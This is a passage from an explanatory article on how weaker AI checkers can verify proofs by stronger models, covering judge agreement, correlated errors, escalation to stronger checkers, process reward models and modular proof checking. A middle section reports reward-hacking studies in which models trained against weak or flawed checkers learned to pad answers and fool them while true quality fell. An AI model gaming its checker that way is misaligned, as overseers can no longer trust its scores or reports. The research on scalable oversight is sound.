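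A checker may also reject a correct proof because of a false remark that the proof never uses, as Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat (2026) found in *LemmaBench*. For example, in the step "since p is prime, it is odd and greater than 1, so p² > p", the remark that p is odd is false when p is 2, but the conclusion needs only that p is greater than 1. In the case they report, GPT-5 rejected a correct proof about group actions because of one such remark. It wrote that the main argument was correct and that the proof never used the remark, but still marked the step as incorrect. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the proof.

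Labeling a step "wrong" because it contains a false statement is defensible, but the rule that one failed step fails the whole proof ignores whether the conclusion depends on that statement. GPT-5.5 passed 49 of 120 of its own proofs when it judged each as a whole, but only 25 when it judged them step by step under this rule.

### Cheap judges with a reference solution

Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave the checkers a reference solution along with each proof. On 200 olympiad-level proofs, gpt-oss-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample is too small to rank the three, but it shows that gpt-oss-120B was at most slightly worse, at about a hundredth of the cost of Opus. (A checker that failed everything would have scored 71.5%.)

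Grayzel attributes the difference from Naik and colleagues' results to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out. The correct answers helped the labellers of PRM800K in much the same way.

Grayzel also combined three cheap models to check 1,000 proofs. Experts had passed 341 of the proofs. The counts below are calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Rule | Correct proofs passed (of 341) | Flawed proofs passed (of 659) | Share of passed proofs that were flawed |
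|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 277 | 63 | 19% |
| Majority of three | 311 | 107 | 26% |
| All three must agree | 265 | 45 | 15% |

A majority vote passed more flawed proofs than the best single judge did, because the other two models were more lenient. Passes were most reliable when all three judges had to agree, but about one in seven was still wrong, even though the judges had the solution.

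### Research-level lemmas

LemmaBench tests models on lemmas from new mathematics preprints, after a model has added the definitions that each lemma needs. In the first round, in September 2025, three models each wrote proofs and judged their own. Experts then read 44 of the proofs that had passed and found that 83% of GPT-5's were correct, along with 80% of DeepSeek-R1's and 67% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The sample is small, and it includes only proofs that had passed, so it doesn't show how many flawed proofs the judges caught.

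In a later round, several models judged one another's proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 49 of its own 120 proofs, while the older DeepSeek-R1 accepted 62 and Gemini 3.1 accepted 79. If GPT-5.5's verdicts were right, DeepSeek-R1 accepted at least 13 flawed proofs and Gemini at least 30. But no expert has judged this round, and GPT-5.5 may have been too strict.

How the checking is organized can matter as much as which model does it. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open research problems. During development, the team found that a model often missed subtle flaws in proofs by the same model, even when it judged them in a separate session. They then divided the checking among several agents. Some compared the problem statement word by word and looked up citations before others examined the reasoning. GPT-5.5 was both producer and checker, so this did not test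 a weaker checker. This version accepted 17 of 214 attempted proofs, and experts confirmed all 17. With so few cases, the true share of accepted proofs that are wrong could still be as high as about 16%.

### When voting helps

Suppose several checkers vote on each wrong step and the majority decides. The invented cases below differ in how the checkers' mistakes are related. The percentages are the share of wrong steps caught.

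| What the checkers miss | One checker | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each misses 30% of wrong steps, independently | 70% | 84% | 95% |
| 20% of wrong steps fool everyone, and each checker independently misses an eighth of the rest | 70% | 79% | 80% |
| The same 30% of wrong steps fool everyone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each misses 60% of wrong steps, independently | 40% | 32% | 21% |

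Voting works in the top row because when one checker misses an error, most of the others usually catch it. Shared blind spots still limit the catch rate, however many checkers are added. In the bottom row, voting lowers the catch rate because most checkers miss most errors. Weak checkers can easily end up in this position, since catch rates fall as producers get stronger.

If one objection were enough to reject a step, five checkers like those in the bottom row would catch 92% of the wrong steps (1 − 0.6⁵). But if each of them also wrongly rejected 10% of correct steps, only 59% of correct steps would pass. This stricter rule would also miss any wrong step that all the checkers accept.

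Real models share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on choosing the better of two responses. They measured the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. A standard formula then converts n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

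n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones (1/0.206 ≈ 4.9). The formula doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

Better judges shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, similarly found higher error correlations among accurate models, and also among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different developers were about as correlated as those of models from the same one, so using judges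 from several companies may not help much.

The mistakes of leading and small models were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the group's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges also added errors, and the majority of the mixed group was right slightly less often than the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

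*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of shared errors. On its multiple-choice questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Weighting the votes

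A vote can also give more weight to better checkers, if someone can work out which they are. Surprisingly, this is possible with almost no labelled examples. Suppose three checkers A, B and C make independent mistakes, are better than guessing, and are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. If their accuracies are a and b, then A and B agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%, then the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

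*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that applies a more general version of this idea to 33 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver chose one. Its choice was right 87.7% of the time on average. Taking the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and a perfect checker would have reached 91.9%. Weaver's weighting of the checkers was important, because choosing answers by a simple average of the scores from ten highly ranked checkers was right only 69.1% of the time.

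If B and C share misconceptions, they agree more often, so the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates A's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues saw smaller gains as they added more checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard examples. Their checkers also ranged up to the size of the producer, and they chose between final answers instead of labelling steps. Weaver shows that a group of imperfect checkers can be much better than its members, but it doesn't test whether such a group can check the reasoning of a producer much more capable than any of them.

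### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger checker

A weak checker can also decide only the easy cases and leave the rest to a strong one. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses policies in which the weak checker gives each step or answer a score between 0 and 1. Depending on the score, the system accepts the step or answer, rejects it, or sends it to the strong checker.

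Suppose w is the true probability that a step is correct. Let consulting the strong checker cost 1, passing a wrong step cost 20, and rejecting a correct step cost 5. The expected costs are then:

- accept: 20(1 − w)
- reject: 5w
- ask the strong checker: 1

Rejecting a step is best when its score w is below 0.2, and accepting it is best when w is above 0.95. Between those thresholds, the system should request a further check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy always has this two-threshold form if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the steps with a score of 0.9 are correct.

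A weak checker is useful only if its scores are sharp as well as calibrated. Scores are sharp when many of them are close to 0 or 1. If 70% of all steps are correct, a checker that gives every step a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would have to ask about every step.

For checkers that aren't calibrated, Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. It also sends the strong checker a small random share of the cases where the weak checker is confident. Without these audits, nobody would discover the errors that the weak checker had confidently passed.

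In a test on small Sudoku puzzles, a model proposed one digit at a time. Asking the strong checker about every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles and took 5.32 calls per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 calls, and the weak checker alone solved 33.6%. The reduction in calls was smaller on the hardest competition problems tested, where the weak checker's scores were less decisive.

The algorithm keeps error rates near a chosen target only on average. If 1% of wrong steps get through, they could all be of one difficult kind, possibly the kind people most need to catch.

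The stronger checker must also be right where the weak one is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap specialised judges with language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, so passing cases to them brought little improvement. There may be no stronger checker for the strongest producer's hardest steps.

### From easy problems to hard ones

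People can label solutions to easy problems even when nobody can reliably label solutions to hard ones. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) proposed training an evaluator on easy problems and using it to rank or reward solutions to hard ones. This assumes that what the evaluator learns about good reasoning carries over to hard problems.

This is plausible when a hard solution is mostly a longer series of familiar steps, but less so when a familiar step stops being valid. An evaluator trained only on proofs about whole numbers, for example, would probably have accepted Lamé's proof. One process reward model did well on ProcessBench but poorly on the harder Hard2Verify, which also suggests that checking skills don't transfer automatically.

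More recently, *AdvancedMathBench* trained a 35-billion-parameter model directly on difficult proofs, rewarding it when its analysis of a proof matched the experts' analysis. The trained checker ran eight times on each proof, and a proof was accepted only if it passed every time. On proofs kept out of training, this method substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. So a fairly small model can be trained to check proofs better than a leading general model, but the training required experts to judge difficult proofs, which easy-to-hard training was meant to avoid.

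### Training a producer against a weak checker

Most of the experiments so far used producers that hadn't been trained against the checker. Training a producer against a weaker checker can make the producer's reasoning easier to follow, but it also rewards anything that fools the checker.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. A checker, either the weaker GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120B, gave each answer credit for the criteria it met from a list. Three leading models served as reference judges but did not influence the training.

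With the weak checker, the training score rose sharply while the reference judges' score levelled off. In medicine, the share of criteria newly credited since the previous test that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the checker supplied something the answer didn't state, much as in the invented justifications that Naik and colleagues found. A producer trained against a checker that fills such gaps would presumably learn to leave out the hardest parts of its proofs.

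The reference judges are fallible. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task with an exact answer. A small model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could calculate which features of a request determined the decision.

Training with the exact checker raised the true score of the model's explanations from 0.731 to 0.871. The researchers then used a flawed checker that tested only whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. The flawed checker's score reached 0.940, but the true score fell to 0.667 because the model had learned to pad its explanations. One explanation listed eight features when three were enough.

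Other flawed checkers did less damage. Random mistakes weakened the training, and using a language model as judge did no measurable harm. The damage a checker does therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as its error rate, and the worst mistakes consistently reward something the producer can learn to do.

Selecting the outputs that a weak checker rates highest can exploit its errors, even when no model is trained against it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* by Reddy and Karmakar (2026), a simple learned checker picked the program it rated highest from many randomly generated ones. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of its pick rose at first, but at 2,048 candidates it had fallen almost to the level of a random pick. Larger pools were more likely to contain a bad program that the checker rated highly. In a larger version of the experiment, quality levelled off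 instead of falling.

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a model against a fixed reward model, and its performance on real tests fell by 90% while the reward kept rising. When they regularly updated the reward model with real test results for a tenth of the cases, the trained model's real performance was six times as high as with the fixed one. The equivalent for written proofs would be to have experts or formal proof checkers regularly label the producer's latest work.

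## Valid steps rejected because they are unfamiliar

Checkers also reject correct steps. Sometimes they have compared the step with their own wrong answer, or don't know a convention that specialists leave unstated. They may also reject a step because it uses an idea they have never seen.

Take the equation x³ = 15x + 4, which Rafael Bombelli studied in the sixteenth century. A checker who knows only ordinary real numbers would fail to confirm any of these lines:

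| Line | Status | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by x gives x² = 15 + 4. | Invalid, because 4 divided by x isn't 4 | Reject it |
| Exactly two of the solutions are negative. | True, but the writer gives no reason | Ask for the reason |
| (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + √−121. | Valid, but it uses numbers the checker has never met | Learn the rules for these numbers, or ask someone who knows them |

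Bombelli's identity is useful for solving x³ = 15x + 4. The standard cubic formula gives a solution containing the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. The identity simplifies these to 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. The checker can confirm that 4 solves the equation, since both sides equal 64, and still believe that the derivation was nonsense. Spelling out the multiplication wouldn't help unless the writer also explained how to calculate with √−1.

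### Heegner's proof

As the two factorisations of 6 showed, numbers of the form x + y√−5 can split into primes in more than one way. The class number one problem asks which square roots of negative numbers give number systems where factorisation into primes is unique. In modern terms, Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that there are nine: √−1, √−2, √−3, √−7, √−11, √−19, √−43, √−67 and √−163. (For the last seven, the number system also includes certain halves, such as ½ + ½√−163.) By 1934, mathematicians knew that the list was missing at most one entry.

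In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a proof that the list was complete. According to Patterson's *The life of Kurt Heegner*, he was a private scholar who worked on electronic engineering and mathematics and never held a university post. Mathematicians did not accept the proof, partly because Heegner had quoted a passage by Heinrich Weber that was known to contain a mistake, although his proof never used the faulty result. GPT-5 rejected the proof about group actions in LemmaBench for much the same reason.

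The number theorist Bryan Birch later gave another explanation. He said that Weber's subject had gone out of fashion, and that by 1952 nobody still knew Weber's algebra well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

Alan Baker and Harold Stark independently solved the problem in 1966, a year after Heegner's death. Patterson writes that mathematicians re-examined Heegner's work only then, and found it sound. In 1969 Stark published a paper about the supposed gap in the proof, which he considered minor. Birch later developed Heegner's ideas into what are now called Heegner points, an important tool in number theory, so the rejection delayed a useful method as well as a theorem.

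Heegner seems to have explained too little in his paper and used methods unfamiliar to its readers. His lack of a university post may also have hurt him, since mathematicians often give the benefit of the doubt to authors they respect. But the case doesn't show how common such rejections are. We know about it because other people proved the same theorem and someone then rechecked his proof. We wouldn't know about a valid proof that was rejected and never rechecked, and many unfamiliar proofs of famous conjectures really are wrong.

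### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move professionals would hardly ever have made in that position. AlphaGo's own model of human play put the probability of a human choosing it at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

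A Go move is valid only in the sense of being legal. Beyond that, it is more or less useful for winning, depending on the rest of the game. Nobody can examine every possible continuation, so the evidence for a move has to come from how games turn out after it. A single win is weak evidence because a player can make a mistake and still win.

Heegner's steps were already valid in 1952. When Baker and Stark later proved the theorem, they confirmed his conclusion but not his reasoning, so someone still had to reread his paper to check the steps.

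### Scoring a step by its continuations

Researchers carried the way programs evaluate Go moves over to mathematical reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cited the search methods used in game-playing programs and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a model continue from the step several times and compared the results with the answer key. The step's score is

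score = continuations that reach the right answer ÷ all continuations.

They also used a simpler rule, which labels a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. With eight continuations per step, the rule produced training data for process reward models without human step labels.

The score measures the chance that a particular model finishes correctly from that point, so a valid step will get a low score if the model can't continue correctly from it. Suppose the problem asks how many whole numbers n from 1 to 100 make n⁴ + 4 prime. The answer is one, since only n = 1 works. The counts below are invented.

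| Step | Valid? | Successes out of 8 | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If n is even, n⁴ + 4 is even and greater than 2, so it isn't prime. | Yes | 6 | 0.75 | good |
| n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2)² − (2n)² | Yes | 0 | 0 | bad |
| For n = 3, n⁴ + 4 = 87 = 3 × 29, which isn't prime. | No, it is 85 | 5 | 0.63 | good |

The second step nearly solves the problem, because a difference of two squares always factors. A model that doesn't see this may go back to testing values of n one at a time and miscount. The third step contains an arithmetic mistake, but it's harmless here because 85 isn't prime either.

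More samples help only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it finishes correctly from a valid step half the time, eight continuations will all fail 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). If it succeeds 5% of the time, all eight will fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

Other labelling rules can make this worse. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) passes a step only if the number of successes exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model can reach the correct answer from a valid step 30% of the time. The step fails 6% of the time if one success in eight attempts is enough, but 81% of the time if four are needed.

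*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) saves computation by starting its search for an error in the middle of a solution. If no continuation from there succeeds, the method treats the first half as very likely to contain the error. When the first half contains an unfamiliar but valid step and the real mistake comes later, the search can identify the valid step as the error and never reach the mistake.

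Wang, Li and colleagues hand-labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems to check their model-generated labels. The best labels shown came from a 70-billion-parameter model and were right 86% of the time. Larger models produced better labels, and the labels were markedly worse when the researchers removed the test questions from the model's training data. This suggests that familiarity with a problem affects the labels, although it doesn't isolate the effect of an unfamiliar method.

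### Hard problems and unusual methods

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied where continuation labels go wrong. They had four small models label solutions from ProcessBench, in which people had already marked the first error. The models sometimes placed the first error too early, which the paper calls under-estimation. These cases were concentrated in problems that the labelling model rarely solved on its own.

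Ding and colleagues partly correct for this by dividing a step's score by the model's success rate on the whole problem, with the result capped at 1. If a model solves a hard problem 20% of the time from scratch and 15% of the time from a given step, the step's score rises from 0.15 to 0.75. But this correction does little for an unusual method on a problem that the model can solve in its own way. If the model succeeds 60% of the time from scratch and 6% of the time from the unusual step, the corrected score is only 0.1. Ding and colleagues also exclude most problems that the labelling model rarely solves, which avoids many bad labels, but the reward model then isn't trained on those problems.

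In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much such labels affect the finished checker by training the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from different sources. The table shows how the resulting checkers did on two parts of ProcessBench. A checker accepts a correct solution only if it passes every step.

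| Source of the training labels | Correct grade-school solutions accepted | Correct olympiad-level solutions accepted | First errors found, olympiad level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 91.2% | 41.3% | 12.7% |
| A larger model acting as judge | 99.0% | 97.1% | 24.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 95.3% | 87.3% | 35.7% |
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 95.9% | 93.8% | 7.4% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison, because both checkers trained on labels for the same 860,000 solutions. On olympiad-level problems, the checker trained on continuation labels rejected most of the correct solutions and also found fewer errors, so it was worse overall, not just stricter. Continuation labels don't always make a checker too strict. The checker in the last row, trained on Math-Shepherd's data, accepted almost everything, including most of the flawed solutions.

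With ten steps per solution and independent mistakes, the first checker would pass only 41% of correct solutions even if it accepted 91.5% of correct steps.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a common test would have hidden the problem. When the checkers picked the best of eight answers to each question, the one trained on the team's own continuation labels had the highest average score of the four. A checker does well on that test by choosing correct final answers, which is close to what continuation scores measure.

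The remedy was to keep a solution for training only if the continuations and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data survived. A checker trained with this method on a larger dataset accepted 85.5% of correct olympiad-level solutions and found the first error in 55.7% of incorrect ones. If the continuations fail after an unusual valid step but the judge accepts the step, the whole solution is dropped. This keeps a wrong label out of the training data, but the checker doesn't learn that the step was valid either.

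Direct measurements of bias against new methods are scarce. None of these experiments sorts correct solutions by how unusual their methods are. ProcessBench's olympiad-level solutions are harder than its grade-school ones, but most may still use standard techniques. A direct test would need several valid solutions to the same problem, some using common methods and others rare ones, matched for length and detail. If a checker rejected the solutions with rare methods more often, difficulty and missing explanations couldn't easily account for the difference.

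### Rewarding progress

Continuation scores can also be useful to people who don't treat them as judgments of validity. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that when the aim is to find right answers, a step's reward should measure progress instead of mathematical correctness. They define progress as the change in a model's chance of success from before the step to after it. To measure it, they use a second model, which they call the prover, rather than the one in training. The score for a step is then

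producer's own chance of success + α × (prover's chance after the step − prover's chance before it),

where α sets how much the prover counts.

A very weak prover fails both before and after almost every step, so it detects no progress. A very strong one doesn't detect progress either, because it succeeds from almost anywhere. For instance, it does equally well whether or not the producer has wasted a line restating the question. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a producer for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of for the change in that chance, the producer learned only to rephrase the question.

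The best prover was sometimes weaker than the producer. In searches for solutions, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one its own size. In reinforcement learning, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter producers. So a weaker model can give a stronger one useful feedback, at least when an answer key shows which continuations succeed.

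However, this feedback can penalise a valid step that the prover doesn't understand. In the invented example below, the prover's chance of success was 50% before either step.

| Step | Producer's chance afterwards | Prover's chance afterwards | Score if α = 0.5 | Score if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 60% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Unfamiliar but better | 80% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With the larger α, the familiar step scores higher, even though the producer is more likely to succeed after the unfamiliar one. The prover's chance of success will recover if later steps make the argument familiar again, but those later steps get the credit.

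In practice, the method seems to have encouraged exploration. Training with progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points compared with rewarding only the final answer. With 16 or 32 attempts guided by the progress scores, the trained model also solved many problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. These solutions were new to the model, but they did not necessarily use unusual methods, and the experiment graded only their final answers.

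### Asking a checker to be stricter

Language models that write out their judgments can also reject fully correct solutions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, from May 2026, calls this an over-critical mistake. With a standard prompt, the small model Qwen3-8B rejected 4% of the correct grade-school solutions in ProcessBench and 27% of the correct solutions in its hardest part. The share of flawed solutions in which it found the first error stayed between 54% and 58%.

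The researchers also tried a prompt that told the checker to recalculate and be as critical as possible. The table shows averages over the four parts of ProcessBench.

| Checker and prompt | Correct solutions accepted | First errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, standard | 85.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, critical | 60.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 82.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, critical | 83.2% | 60.6% |

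The larger model became slightly better at both tasks. The smaller one found 4 percentage points more errors but rejected 25 points more of the correct solutions. Telling a weak checker to be suspicious may mostly make it object to things it doesn't understand.

The paper then adjusted the checker's strictness by changing its internal activity. The researchers recorded Qwen3-8B's activity at the paragraph break just before it judged a step, and compared cases where it caught an error with cases where it missed one. Adding the average difference to the model's activity made it stricter, and a similar adjustment made it more lenient. On competition problems, the best strict setting reduced under-critical mistakes by 33.3%, and the best lenient setting reduced over-critical mistakes by 56.5%. But applying either adjustment to every solution reduced one kind of mistake and increased the other.

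A more selective version first estimates whether a solution is likely to be correct, then chooses which adjustment to make. On the difficult Hard2Verify test, it raised the share of correct solutions that a 20-billion-parameter checker accepted from 76.2% to 81.0%, and the share of first errors the checker found from 28.5% to 37.3%.

These experiments suggest that the checker may lean towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes its reasons. If so, its objection to an unfamiliar step could just justify a verdict it had already reached. But the published examples of over-critical mistakes are quibbles about wording and rounding, such as an objection that a solution hadn't made clear which side of a rectangle was its length. The results therefore show that the checker's strictness can be adjusted, but not that adjusting it would help with unfamiliar steps.

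### Training away from a better method

False rejections during training can change which methods a producer learns. Suppose a producer has two valid methods for a kind of problem, each taking ten steps. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and the checker passes every step, and 0 otherwise. Assume the checker's mistakes are independent.

- The familiar method gives the right answer 60% of the time, and the checker passes each step 99% of the time. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.54.
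- The better method gives the right answer 80% of the time, but the checker passes each step only 90% of the time. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28.

Training will therefore favour the method that works less often. As a simple model, suppose the producer starts by using the two methods equally often, and each round of training multiplies each method's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After five rounds, the producer will use the familiar method about 97% of the time. The producer's average reward will have risen from 0.41 to 0.53, so anyone watching only the reward would think training was going well, but its share of right answers will have fallen from 70% to 61%.

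The better method would need a pass rate of about 96% per step to earn as much as the familiar one. The result also depends on how many steps are unfamiliar. If only one of the ten steps passes at 90% and the rest pass at 99%, the better method earns 0.66, more than the familiar method.

The rewards also depend on how the system combines step labels. If it rewards a right answer with the average of its step labels, instead of requiring every step to pass, the familiar method gets 0.59 and the better one 0.72. But a solution with one fatal error would then lose only a tenth of its reward.

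### Whether the bias is worth bearing

Some bias against unfamiliar steps may be reasonable if it protects against persuasive errors, since the producer can often retry a rejected idea or explain it better. Suppose the producer also has a third method that gives the right answer 90% of the time but always includes one invalid step. The strict checker catches that step 70% of the time, and the lenient one catches it 10% of the time. The lenient checker passes each valid step 99% of the time, whether or not it is familiar, while the strict one passes unfamiliar valid steps 90% of the time, as before.

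| Method | Average reward with the strict checker | Average reward with the lenient checker |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and valid | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar, valid and better | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Persuasive but invalid | 0.25 | 0.74 |

The strict checker steers training towards a sound but second-best method, while the lenient one steers it towards an invalid method. If the aim is reasoning that people can trust, the strict checker is the better choice here. A catch rate of 10% is plausible, since *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* reports that Qwen2.5-72B found the first error in only about 10% of the flawed solutions from Hard2Verify.

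But the protection in this example comes from catching errors, which distrusting new ideas doesn't always do. Lamé's step was persuasive because it looked like a familiar fact about whole numbers. A checker that rejected unfamiliar steps and accepted familiar ones would have accepted Lamé's step and rejected Heegner's proof. The critical prompt was a poor tradeoff for Qwen3-1.7B, which accepted correct work much less often and became only slightly better at finding errors.

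The bias also causes more mistaken rejections as producers improve. Suppose a checker rejects whatever it can't confirm, which includes 90% of wrong steps and 10% of valid ones. If 500 out of 1,000 steps are wrong, it will reject 450 wrong steps and 50 valid ones. If a better producer makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 steps, the same checker will reject 18 wrong steps and 98 valid ones. Most of its rejections will then be mistaken, although its error rates haven't changed.

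A checker can reduce this problem by recording "I can't confirm this" separately from "this is wrong". Training can then withhold the reward for an unconfirmed step without penalising it as an error, and a person or a stronger checker can examine some of the unconfirmed steps. If someone can write a formal version of a step, a proof-checking program can determine whether it is valid, because the program applies the same rules to unfamiliar arguments as to familiar ones.

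## Splitting steps until a weak checker can follow

A checker who can't confirm a step can ask the producer to split it into smaller ones. If the producer keeps splitting, every step should eventually become small enough for a weak checker to follow. Formal proof is the extreme case, with steps so small that a program can check them. For arguments in ordinary language, someone has to decide where to stop splitting, and someone has to write the smaller steps.

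### One line expanded twice

Suppose a proof contains the line "n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n". The table shows this line split into three steps and then into eight.

| First expansion | Second expansion |
|---|---|
| 1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1) | 1a. n³ − n = n(n² − 1) |
| | 1b. n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1) |
| 2. This is a product of three consecutive numbers, so it is a multiple of 2 and of 3. | 2a. Either n or n − 1 is even, so the product is a multiple of 2. |
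| | 2b. Every whole number n has the form 3k, 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. |
| | 2c. In these cases 3 divides n, n − 1 and n + 1 respectively, so the product is a multiple of 3. |
| 3. So it is a multiple of 6. | 3a. 2 and 3 share no factor greater than 1. |
| | 3b. If a and b share no factor greater than 1, any multiple of both is a multiple of ab. |
| | 3c. So the product is a multiple of 2 × 3 = 6. |

The first expansion supplies the idea of factoring n³ − n into three consecutive numbers. As with x⁴ + 4, a checker can confirm the factorization without having thought of it.

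The second expansion adds no new idea, but it includes two facts that the first left out: the list of cases is complete (line 2b), and 2 and 3 have no common factor (line 3a). Line 3a matters because 12 is a multiple of both 4 and 6 but not of their product, 24. A checker who had seen only the first expansion might accept the same inference for 4 and 6.

Line 3b could be split further, since it is a general rule that needs its own proof. *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026) describes a trade-off for software that expands proof sketches into formal proofs. A coarse sketch leaves the software with hard claims to prove, while a very fine one requires the producer to write nearly the whole formal proof.

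### Proofs rewritten as modules

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, keep proofs in ordinary language but give them some of the structure of formal ones. A language model rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. In the example above, one module could have the premise "n is a whole number", the conclusion "3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1)", and lines 2b and 2c as its proof.

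A dependency graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. It can't contain a loop, because then lemma A could rely on lemma B while B relied on A, and both would pass a local check even if both were false. The modules also form a hierarchy for sharing premises. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in the section inherits that premise.

A model then checks each module in a separate call. The call includes the module, any inherited premises, and the premises and conclusions of the modules that this module uses, but not their proofs. The model must check that the module's proof establishes its conclusion, assuming the other modules are correct, and that the proof meets the conditions of every result it uses.

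In one case, an AI-written solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proved that "S cannot contain both d and −d". A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader of the original had to look back to notice the change. The rewritten version put the earlier statement next to the proof that used it, and the checker rejected the lemma.

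Barkallah and colleagues also prove that the amount of text needed for each check doesn't have to grow with the length of the proof. Suppose every module has at most 300 words, uses at most five others, and inherits premises from at most three. The checker never needs more than 9 × 300 = 2,700 words per check. The number of checks still grows with the number of modules. The theorem assumes that somebody has already written the proof in this form, and it doesn't show that the checker's verdicts will be right.

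### Tests on competition proofs and research papers

In the full system, a further call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof, discards any that apply only to the rewrite, and matches the rest to the original steps. The system can also repeat the process several times and treat a step as wrong if any run flags it.

On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared this system with a model that judged all the steps in a single reading. Both methods used only GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, both had caught around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular system wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

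Research papers were much harder to check. The team collected 100 mathematics preprints whose authors had later reported correcting a lemma or theorem, with 109 known errors. (An appendix gives the final number of papers as 35.) The modular method found more errors than the single reading did, but even after eight runs both missed roughly 40%. Both raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may be real errors that the authors never disclosed. A checker got credit for naming the right lemma even if it gave a bad reason.

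The third test also required the checker to give the right reason. GPT-5.5 checked 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof on which the referees had agreed. In one run, it found 66% of the 24 errors with modules and 54% without. About three quarters of its objections were correct in both conditions. The difference in errors found is only about three, which is weak evidence by itself but is consistent with the other two tests.

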